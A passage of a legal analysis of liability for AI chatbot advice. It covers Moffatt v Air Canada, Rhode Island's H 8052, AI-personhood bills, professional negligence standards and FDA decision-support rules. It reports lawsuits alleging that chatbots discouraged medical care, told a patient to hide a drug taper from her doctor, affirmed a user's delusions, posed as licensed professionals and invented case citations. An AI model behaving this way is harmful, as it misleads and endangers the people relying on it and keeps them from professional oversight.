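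To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. In February 2024 the tribunal found for Moffatt on every element. A link in the chatbot's answer led to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

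Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal said that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate legal entity was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied, though commentators often report it as the airline's own claim. Even if the chatbot counted as a servant, the argument was weak, because a company is ordinarily liable for what its servants say in the course of their work.

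The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and the chatbot's statement as the airline's own, so it could hold the airline responsible, as it would for a printed page, without relying on vicarious liability. According to Whittaker, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of companies that present a chatbot as communicating on their behalf. On this approach, the pharmacy chain could be liable to the woman on warfarin whether its website chatbot was System A or System B.

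The tribunal still had to find that Air Canada was negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and this finding is the least supported part of its decision. Air Canada had supplied no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal had no evidence of how it was built or tested and little to go on besides the wrong answer. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have won by showing careful training and testing, or by relying on a disclaimer in its terms of use. If other courts infer carelessness as readily, companies will in practice be almost strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. However, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned private-law scholars that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A better-prepared company could also make such a claim much harder to win.

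### What Rhode Island's H 8052 would have done

Rhode Island legislators proposed a bill to help victims who cannot prove that anyone was careless. According to What's Up Newp, they reasoned when announcing the 2025 version that if an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended, the victim probably has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. The 2026 version is H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026).

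H 8052 would make a developer liable for an injury caused by its AI system, "regardless of the degree of care" the developer took, if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The bill excludes defamation. The developer is also not liable if a user, or an intermediary that modified the system, intended the harmful conduct or negligently caused it.

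H 8052 makes the developer strictly liable, but only if the system's own conduct falls below a human standard. An employer is liable for a nurse's negligence in the same way, so the bill amounts to vicarious liability with an imaginary human in the employee's place. Because of the words "of sound mind", the developer cannot use the chatbot's limitations as a defense, much as the owner of the hayrick could not use his own.

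The liability clause does not specify which human to compare the AI with. A neighbour who says ibuprofen is safe may owe the woman no duty of care, while a pharmacist who says so is negligent. One of the bill's defences refers to humans "who perform the same function", so the pharmacist seems the better comparison for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. System A and System B would both fail the test. The exclusion for negligent users covers only negligence that caused the system's conduct, so the woman's carelessness in trusting the answer would not trigger it. It might apply if she had carelessly left warfarin out of her question.

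For torts that require a mental state, the jury would decide whether a human who took similar actions in similar circumstances would probably have had that mental state. If so, the law would presume that the AI system had it too. To rebut this presumption, the developer would have to persuade the jury that the system lacked the mental state, and it could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

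**The human-standard defence.** The developer has an "absolute defense" if it proves that the system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This adds little protection against a claim based on the system's negligence, because a claimant who proves that a human would have been negligent has already shown that the system fell short of that standard. The defence matters more because it also bars claims under the common law and existing statutes.

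Suppose the chatbot misses an interaction so obscure that a reasonable pharmacist would miss it too, but the drug-interaction check would have caught it at little cost. The developer was negligent under Hand's formula to leave out the check, but H 8052 would give it a complete defence. The bill, which was meant to help victims, would therefore have taken away some claims they already have.

The developer also has an absolute defence, the capabilities-failure defence, if the system merely fell short of the performance that the user intended or reasonably expected, and a human who acted the same way would not have committed a tort or crime. For example, if a developer advertises a scan-reading tool as better than any radiologist, but it is only as good as a competent one and misses a tumour, the patient could not recover damages from the developer.

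Lior uses "capabilities failure" for a malfunction and "alignment failure" for a system that pursues goals different from those people gave it. Although System B's lack of information is a capabilities failure, its developer cannot use the defence, because a pharmacist who gave the same answer would be negligent.

### The 2025 bill compared

The earlier bill, H 5224 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2025), was narrower in most respects.

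| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and certain models derived from them | Any AI system that fits a broad definition |
| Who can claim | Only people who were not using the system | Users and non-users |
| When a user's or intermediary's role protects the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
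| Effect of the two defences | They defeat only the new strict liability | They also defeat claims under existing law |

The woman who asked the chatbot herself would have had no claim under H 5224, because she was a user. If a pharmacist had asked on her behalf, she would have counted as a non-user, but the developer could have argued that any pharmacist can anticipate mistakes by a chatbot. H 8052 would cover her in both cases.

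H 8052 seems to have been adapted from the old text in a hurry. It dropped the definition of a "covered model" but kept the term in both defences, so a court would have had to guess which systems those defences protected.

Neither bill became law. A House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same with its companion bill in March. The House Judiciary Committee held H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) includes H 8052 among the bills that failed that year.

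### Rebutting the presumption for System B but not System A

H 8052's presumption is one of the few legal rules under which the difference between Systems A and B could affect a verdict. Suppose that both developers trained their systems on the same library of drug leaflets, and the woman sues each for deceit. A jury might decide that a person who had read those leaflets would have known that ibuprofen was dangerous with warfarin. The presumption would then apply to both systems. (The jury might also reject it for both, on the ground that a pharmacist who gives one wrong answer has probably forgotten rather than lied.)

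System B's developer could rebut the presumption with a test. It might ask the system 500 yes-or-no questions about warfarin and painkillers, worded in many ways, with "safe" the right answer to half. If System B got about 250 right, it did no better than chance, which is good evidence that it did not know the answer. The developer could add evidence about training, for example that the relevant leaflets had been scanned too badly for any system to learn from them.

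If System A's developer ran the same test, its system might get 480 right, which would support the woman's case. The developer would then need a narrower argument, such as that the information about bleeding played no part in this particular answer. Proving that would require evidence from inside the model. Yao thinks interpretability, the study of models' internal activity, cannot yet provide strong enough evidence for a tort case.

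The evidence must concern functional understanding. Neither developer could argue that its system is not conscious, because H 8052 rules out the defence that AI systems cannot have mental states. The presumption relies on attributed understanding, because the jury infers the system's state of mind from how a person would have behaved.

Proving System B's ignorance might still hurt its developer, because recklessness is also enough for deceit under *Derry v Peek*. The test shows that System B had nothing to base its answer on, and a person who assures a patient that a drug is safe without any idea whether it is would be reckless. Proof of ignorance therefore helps the developer only where the tort requires actual knowledge.

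The patient would rarely need the presumption. She could recover compensation under H 8052 by showing that the same answer from a human would have been negligent, and negligence requires no particular mental state. The presumption would matter mainly if proving deceit entitled her to more than compensation, such as punitive damages, which the bill does not mention.

### Objections from the technology industry and business groups

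TechNet (2026), a lobbying network of technology companies, asked the committee in a letter to abandon H 8052, claiming that strict liability "removes the incentive" to invest in safety. That is not true in general, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing injuries. The bill's approach also has more precedent than TechNet suggests, since employers have long paid for their employees' torts even when the employers themselves were careful.

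TechNet has a better argument about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The original developer cannot monitor or withdraw such a model. Under H 8052, if a clinic carefully adapted the model and it then gave the wrong answer about ibuprofen, the original developer could be liable even if it had never heard of the clinic. The clinic could be liable too, because the bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) as a developer. The bill does not divide the cost between them. H 5224 largely avoided this problem by covering only very expensive models. Without that limit, a student who fine-tuned a small model at home could face strict liability.

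TechNet also objects in its letter that the presumption "improperly anthropomorphizes" AI, arguing that AI systems have no intent or knowledge and generate text from statistical patterns. But courts already attribute intent to corporations, as Gervais and Nay point out, and the bill requires no more than that for AI. TechNet's description would also fit Systems A and B equally well, although only one of them can answer the 500 questions. A developer that thinks the comparison with a person misrepresents how its system works can try to prove that in rebuttal.

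Under H 8052, the human-standard defence refers to the function that the system was performing when the injury occurred. When that function is answering a question about drug interactions, a court can use the standard of a pharmacist. This weakens TechNet's objection that there is no human standard for a model that can do almost anything. The objection is stronger where no human does the same work, as with a tool that calculates doses from hundreds of features of a patient's record. The claimant has to trace the injury only to the system's conduct, so TechNet's worry about tracing it to a particular development decision seems misplaced.

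The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, argues that developers often cannot see how deployers use their models, and that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. Much of its letter repeats what it wrote about H 5224, including the claim that the bill concerns harm to "non-users", which was no longer true. The principle that responsibility follows control works well when a deployer has been careless, but H 8052 already protects the developer in most such cases. The principle does not help when everyone performed their own step carefully and the patient was injured anyway. It also fits a business that builds a product on someone else's model better than it fits a company that offers its own chatbot to the public, as the developer in the warfarin case does.

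### Missouri, Ohio and California

Some legislators have tried to keep people responsible by declaring that AI has no mind. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* summarises a proposed "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act", under which state law would treat no AI system as sentient or conscious. No system could be a person, a spouse, a company director or an owner of property, and any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system would be void. A similar Senate bill, the Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would also let courts hold parent companies liable if they had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

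The declaration about consciousness would change almost nothing in the warfarin case, because none of the patient's claims depends on the chatbot being conscious. Missouri courts could still admit evidence that System A contained the information about bleeding. H 8052 is also compatible with the declaration, since a legislature can deny that machines are conscious and still attribute mental states to them to hold a company liable.

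The Missouri House bill's rules on responsibility could hurt the patient. They assign responsibility for harm to "the deployer or user who directed or employed the AI", and the woman on warfarin is a user. The developer or deployer may be liable for a defect, but a careful developer whose product was not defective could argue that she was responsible for her own injury. Developers and deployers that followed specified risk-management standards would also avoid punitive damages for negligence. Although the bill emphasizes human responsibility, it would give her less protection than H 8052 would.

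A Missouri House committee approved the combined bills 10 to 0. LegiScan's *MO HB1746* (2026) lists another vote in favour, 9 to 0, on 30 March 2026 and no later action, so the House bill died when the session ended in May.

Ohio's House Bill 469 follows the same pattern. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed". Cory Scott, head of a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, advised legislators to replace "sentience" with "consciousness", because animals are sentient but nobody would let them make important decisions. The change would make the bill's declaration more precise without affecting who pays. In November 2025 the bill was before a committee, and Claggett was planning amendments.

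California barred the same excuse without taking a position on machine minds. Its AB 316 became law in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Yao explains that under the law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

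AB 316 would have barred Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, though the tribunal rejected that argument anyway. It would help the woman on warfarin less, because it removes a defence without creating a claim.

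## Applying professional duties to AI advice

Courts hold a pharmacist to the standard of her profession even when she is reading out a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen. A company whose chatbot answers the patient directly has no licence and says it isn't a doctor. But several people are now suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT did a doctor's work anyway.

### The competent practitioner

The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to take either precaution. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.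 English courts apply the same test to pharmacists, solicitors and other professionals, and American courts also give great weight to professional custom.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited how far courts defer to professional practice. A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the senior doctor did not come when a nurse called her. His heart stopped and he suffered brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a tube in his windpipe even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The House of Lords decided in favour of the health authority, but said that a court can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. The experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion.

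Both tests concern conduct. A doctor who follows a sound practice but has forgotten the reasons for it is not negligent as long as somebody can give those reasons in court. The reasons don't have to explain how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A profession could defend its use of an opaque AI tool in the same way, with good evidence of how often the tool is right and how bad its mistakes are.

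*Bolitho* would matter if a whole profession came to trust AI too much. Suppose most pharmacists stop looking up drug interactions because their chatbot is nearly always right. Under *Bolam* alone, each could defend the omission by showing that most other pharmacists do the same. *Bolitho* lets a court find the common practice unreasonable, because the check takes a minute and a missed interaction can cause a major bleed.

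### Explaining risks to the patient

A professional who recommends a treatment must explain its risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon did not tell a 19-year-old with back pain that his operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient was paralysed afterwards. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, regardless of what other doctors usually disclose. Many American states still judge disclosure by professional custom instead.

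The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

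*Montgomery* is one of the few rules in this area that are openly about understanding, specifically the patient's. The court described a dialogue meant to help the patient understand her condition and her options, and said a doctor cannot achieve this by bombarding her with technical information or demanding a signature.

The legal duty doesn't depend on whether the person explaining a risk has any inner grasp of it. If a chatbot told the woman on warfarin about the risk of bleeding, suggested paracetamol and answered her questions correctly, she would have everything *Montgomery* is meant to give her, even if Searle is right that the chatbot understands nothing. In practice, a chatbot still needs functional understanding, because no script can cover every question patients will ask. But System A's information did the woman no good, because neither system told her about the danger.

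In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court decided which alternative treatments a doctor has to mention. A man had died of a heart condition, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have discussed treating him with an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. The court applied *Bolam* and held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she does not consider reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports her view. This rule would not defeat a claim by the woman on warfarin, since paracetamol is the standard alternative. She could also prove causation easily, because hardly anyone with a sore back would accept nearly three times the rate of major bleeding when a safer painkiller was available.

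### When a professional relies on AI

Most of the evidence about what happens when a professional trusts a chatbot comes from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man injured on a flight filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers vouched for them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) collects later examples, including *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. In a Massachusetts case, a senior lawyer tried to blame interns for the errors.

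ChatGPT is not a legal agent, so the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for what it contains. American federal courts require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file, and judges were able to impose sanctions under that duty without any new rule about AI. Lawyers in the early sanctions cases said they did not know that a chatbot could make up a case. Restrepo and colleagues point out that this excuse has become less convincing since the American Bar Association and several state bars told lawyers to learn the limits of these tools before using them for clients.

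A lawyer's state of mind affects whether a court imposes sanctions. The judge in *Mata* sanctioned the lawyers because they had acted in bad faith, consciously avoiding signs that the cases were fake. In *United States v. Cohen*, where bad faith was not established, the court declined to impose sanctions. A client who sues for malpractice after a lawyer's unchecked citation loses the case doesn't have to prove bad faith. The client has to prove only that a competent lawyer would have checked the citation and that the case would otherwise have gone better.

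Restrepo and colleagues also argue that such inventions are foreseeable because they arise from a partly deterministic mechanism. They build a very small model of how a chatbot chooses its next words. The model uses a few numbers to represent each of four kinds of text (facts, correct analysis, a hard legal question and a fabrication) and always picks the kind that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. In their simulated brief, the model repeats the facts twice, produces six pieces of correct analysis, and then invents a case. They conclude that the hard question is the main trigger.

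In the paper's own simulation, however, the hard question delays the invented case, if anything. Each piece of correct analysis adds more to the score for a fabrication than to the score for further correct analysis (0.72 against 0.64, before weighting), while the hard question lowers the score for a fabrication by more (−0.28 against −0.16). The simulation is an illustration and a weak basis for claims about when real chatbots fail. The practical warning is more convincing: a lawyer who finds the first few citations correct may stop checking too soon.

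The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has set out what competent use of AI involves for English lawyers. Mandagere lists its examples of likely breaches, which include using a system without properly investigating or testing it, putting confidential material into an insecure system, and giving a client output that nobody has reviewed. A lawyer who has AI estimate a claim's prospects without telling the client is also likely to be in breach, although telling the client doesn't excuse careless work.

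The Taskforce also requires lawyers to understand the AI they use well enough to explain how it helps the client. This requirement concerns the lawyer's understanding rather than the AI's. A solicitor needs to know what the tool is good at, how it goes wrong and how she would notice. The requirement can't sensibly extend to explaining the model's internal activity, which even its developers often can't explain.

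According to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, doctors face the same legal risk when they approve AI assessments without using their own judgement, and institutions that authorise the tools have to supervise their use. The firm advises telling patients when AI is used and what its limits are. Whether a doctor breaches *Montgomery* by not telling a patient about the AI probably depends on how she used it. A patient would hardly care that her pharmacist used a chatbot to find the right page of a drug reference, but she might care a great deal if the pharmacist relied on the chatbot alone.

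If the pharmacist reads out "ibuprofen is safe" without checking, the woman on warfarin has a strong claim, because no responsible body of pharmacists would approve the combination for a sore back without a warning. It makes no difference which system the pharmacist used, because looking up the two drugs would have exposed either system's mistake. Asking again in different words might have exposed System A's mistake, but not System B's.

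### When failing to use AI is negligent

Mandagere reports that the Taskforce treats AI like any other tool available to a professional, so failing to use it can be a breach of duty. The Taskforce's example is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who doesn't advise a client to consider using AI to help review a large volume of documents. Whether this breached the solicitor's duty would depend on professional bodies' rules and guidance.

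*Bolam* protects professionals who work without AI for as long as a responsible body of their colleagues does the same. *Bolitho* could end that protection earlier. The Supreme Court of Washington State did something similar in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), when it held two ophthalmologists liable for failing to give a young woman a glaucoma test. Their profession did not routinely test people under 40, but the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the disease could blind her.

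A court that followed *Helling* would weigh how much the tool improves results against what it costs and what new mistakes it introduces. Drug-interaction software already passes that test easily. A pharmacist who relied on her memory and forgot a warfarin interaction would be negligent partly because she didn't use the software. A general chatbot is a harder case, since she would still have to check its answer against the reference she could have opened in the first place.

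### Suits accusing OpenAI of practising medicine

When a chatbot advises the public directly, there may be no professional to sue. English law doesn't automatically hold an amateur to a professional's standard. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears, and the judge required the care of a reasonable jeweller, not a surgeon. OpenAI could argue that it resembles the jeweller. But people suing it in California argue that the law forbids practising medicine without a licence.

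Scott Winters, the Florida pastor with the pulmonary embolism, filed the most developed version of this claim on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and wrote him a recovery plan. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. Hours before the embolism, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot called it "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots. Early answers had told him to see a doctor, but he says this advice became rarer as the conversations got longer.

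Winters's legal theory is negligence per se, under which a breach of a safety statute counts as evidence of carelessness. California presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belongs to the group the statute protects. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took reasonable care. He relies on two statutes. One prohibits practising medicine without a licence. The other, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits AI systems from using words that imply that a licensed human is giving the advice.

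The second statute took effect on 1 January 2026, and Winters had his embolism in July 2025, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have violated it. He also relies mostly on the chatbot's confident tone to argue that it claimed to have a licence. The older statute fits better, because giving a personal diagnosis with a treatment plan looks a lot like practising medicine. A court would still have to treat the chatbot's words as OpenAI's own conduct, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada.

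Tech Justice Law, which represents Winters, also alleges that the chatbot wrote phrases such as "I understand" when it had no "genuine understanding of human safety needs". The complaint uses this allegation to support a separate claim about missing warnings. The licensing claim does not depend on it, because Systems A and B would be equally unlicensed, just as a brilliant surgeon and a fraud both break the law if they operate without a licence.

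OpenAI replied to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. Its spokesman, quoted in ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), added that treating chatbots as the only influence on medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. This is partly an argument about causation, which is fair where a patient ignored other advice. The reply is awkward for a company that reported in January that 40 million people a day ask its chatbot about healthcare. The case has joined the coordinated San Francisco proceeding, according to ArentFox Schiff.

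The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for coming off her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Wan took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. She was losing her job at Amazon and, with interviews ahead, worried that the drug was affecting her speech. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the plan began on 16 January and would have taken her to zero in about 25 days. Before an appointment on 29 January, the chatbot allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

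The length of the schedule may not be the strongest part of the parents' case. The drug's American label, which EconoTimes cites, recommends stopping in stages over at least two weeks, and the schedule lasted 25 days. The more serious allegations concern ChatGPT's responses during the taper. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that Wan had seizures as the dose fell and that ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. She raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. A competent doctor would have treated the seizures as a reason to stop the taper.

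Sudden death in epilepsy can happen even to people who take their medicine, so the parents will need evidence that the taper contributed. Her blood level of the drug, 0.64 micrograms per millilitre against a laboratory range of 3 to 14, is some evidence that it did. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, but that doesn't resolve a claim about the version she used. No court had decided any of the claims by 28 October.

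According to the complaint in the Winters case, California's licensing law has a safe harbour for some unlicensed health advisers, which may help to separate these cases from milder ones. Advisers must disclose that they have no licence, and they lose the protection if they recommend stopping a prescription drug or wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. A plan to stop lamotrigine is clearly a recommendation to stop a prescription drug, so the safe harbour would not cover it.

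The theory is more strained for mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a California suit alleging that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment. According to the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, told GPT-4o during a manic episode that he believed he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that this was a delusion, it suggested that he might have a "divine calling". He later survived a suicide attempt. His claims include defective design and negligence under the state's business code. A psychiatrist who talked to a patient like this would be grossly negligent, but the chatbot seems to have acted less like an unlicensed psychiatrist than like a disciple, so the design claim describes the danger better.

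Even if a chatbot clearly did a doctor's work, its lack of a licence may not by itself prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that she still had to prove that he lacked skill or care, because the licensing law existed to protect people from unskilled treatment. The state's legislature later changed the rule. A California court could reach a similar result by asking whether the licensing violation caused the injury. It would then have to apply the ordinary test for professional negligence, comparing the chatbot's advice with what a competent professional would have said.

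### Legal advice and the new licensing laws

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is suing over legal advice that ChatGPT gave to Dela Torre, who was in a dispute with the insurer. She allegedly used the chatbot to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and later to start a new lawsuit. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the insurer's claim that OpenAI's "unlicensed practice of law" helped her abuse the court system. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. Its usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice without a licensed professional.

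Nippon seems to have a harder case than Winters. Licensing rules for lawyers mainly protect clients from bad advice, and the insurer was never the client. Courts also have ways of dealing with people who file too many motions. If an opponent could sue whoever helped a litigant write those motions, people who can't afford a lawyer might lose one of their few sources of help.

Legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for chatbots. California's section 4999.9 regulates what a system calls itself or implies about itself. Pennsylvania is enforcing an older law to similar effect. ArentFox Schiff reports that the state sued Character.AI in May, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. An invented licence number is much better evidence of posing as a professional than a confident tone is. The firm also lists new statutes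 in Delaware and Tennessee among those that may apply to AI tools that diagnose or recommend treatment.

According to the law firm Orrick, a Rhode Island law in force since 22 June 2026 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, and companies will presumably argue that their chatbots fall under one of these exemptions.

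These laws apply whether or not an AI system really understands. California's is meant to stop people from attributing a professional's knowledge to a chatbot just because it uses a professional title. Rhode Island's would apply even to a perfect AI therapist, which makes sense only if a licence guarantees something that good answers do not.

### What a licence certifies

The case for licences is that they certify judgement, which exams measure badly. A medical student who passes the written exams has also spent years with patients under supervision, and her score is a reasonable guide to her ability partly because she gained the knowledge and the experience together. A language model can pass the same exams without that experience, so its score may be a weaker guide to how it will handle a frightened patient who leaves out the most important symptom.

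Two studies described by ArentFox Schiff support this. In a randomised experiment by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants, chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details. People who used the chatbots to work through the same kind of case chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. These users left out symptoms, and the chatbots did not ask about them. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

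The best reply so far comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Deciding what to ask next is a large part of clinical judgement, and the system was much better at it than the doctors.

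The argument that test scores miss judgement is therefore much weaker than it was, at least for diagnosis, but it still applies to dealing with patients. The people in the Oxford experiment didn't answer every question clearly, as a simulated case does. Better questioning might close much of that gap, but Microsoft's study doesn't show how the system would do with someone who, like Wan, wants to hear that her plan is working.

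A licence also makes a doctor accountable, which a test score cannot do. A regulator can investigate her, restrict her work or strike her off, and she knows this when she treats a patient. Licensing boards assess what candidates do and make sure somebody answers for it afterwards, but they have never checked whether doctors have conscious understanding. If accountability is the main value of a licence, a better AI system doesn't remove the need for it, but a legislature could also provide it by holding the company responsible for the advice.

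Microsoft's results put more pressure on doctors than on chatbot makers. If the system's lead on simulated cases carries over to real patients, a hospital that refuses to consult such a system may eventually struggle to defend that choice under *Bolitho*. Missing most of the very hard cases did not in itself make the physicians negligent, because *Bolam* requires competence and competent doctors miss hard diagnoses.

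For the same reason, high average performance would not protect the company in the warfarin case if a court held its chatbot to a pharmacist's standard. The system could beat physicians on rare diseases and still approve ibuprofen for a woman on warfarin, which a competent pharmacist would not do. But she would struggle to show that one answer about a painkiller amounted to practising medicine, since a neighbour could have told her the same thing. Her case would be stronger if the company had sold the chatbot as a health assistant and invited her to upload her records. The system would then have her list of medicines, and a pharmacist with that list would be expected to read it, even if she forgot to mention the warfarin.

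## Classifying medical software by what the clinician can review

Courts apply professional duties after someone gets hurt, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts earlier. A company generally needs the FDA's permission before selling a medical device that carries more than a low risk, and software can be a medical device. Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify for the exemption, a company must, among other things, let the professional check why the software recommends something, but it does not have to show that the software understands anything.

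### The four criteria in the Cures Act

Software companies lobbied for a clear limit on FDA's powers. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), they feared that FDA was about to regulate stand-alone medical software broadly. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took five categories of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. For decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now sets four criteria, and software must meet all of them. FDA explains how it reads them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

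1. The company does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A single glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings count as a pattern.
2. The company intends the software to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical guidelines or approved drug labels.
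3. The company intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition. FDA thinks that software fails this criterion if its purpose is to replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. The company intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

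The independent-review criterion is the hardest one for a tool built on a language model to meet. FDA recommends that the developer tell the professional what the tool is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The developer should also describe the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation in plain language. For each patient, the tool should point out anything missing or unexpected in the record.

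FDA can treat software as a device even when its developer has disclosed a good deal about it. In one FDA example, a tool reads written records and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. FDA would still treat the tool as a device because the developer did not adequately disclose what it takes from the record, how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

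The FDA also wants the professional to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. That is easy with a program that matches a record to a guideline, but hard with a language model, which can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached some other way. This may not matter much for a drug interaction, since the pharmacist only has to check whether the drug's label supports the advice.

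### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January, but none of these versions binds a court. The law firm Cooley describes the updates as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The most useful change for developers concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation of the third criterion, although FDA still thinks a specific directive fails it. FDA will not, however, enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. A tool may therefore recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. "Use paracetamol instead of ibuprofen" would probably qualify too.

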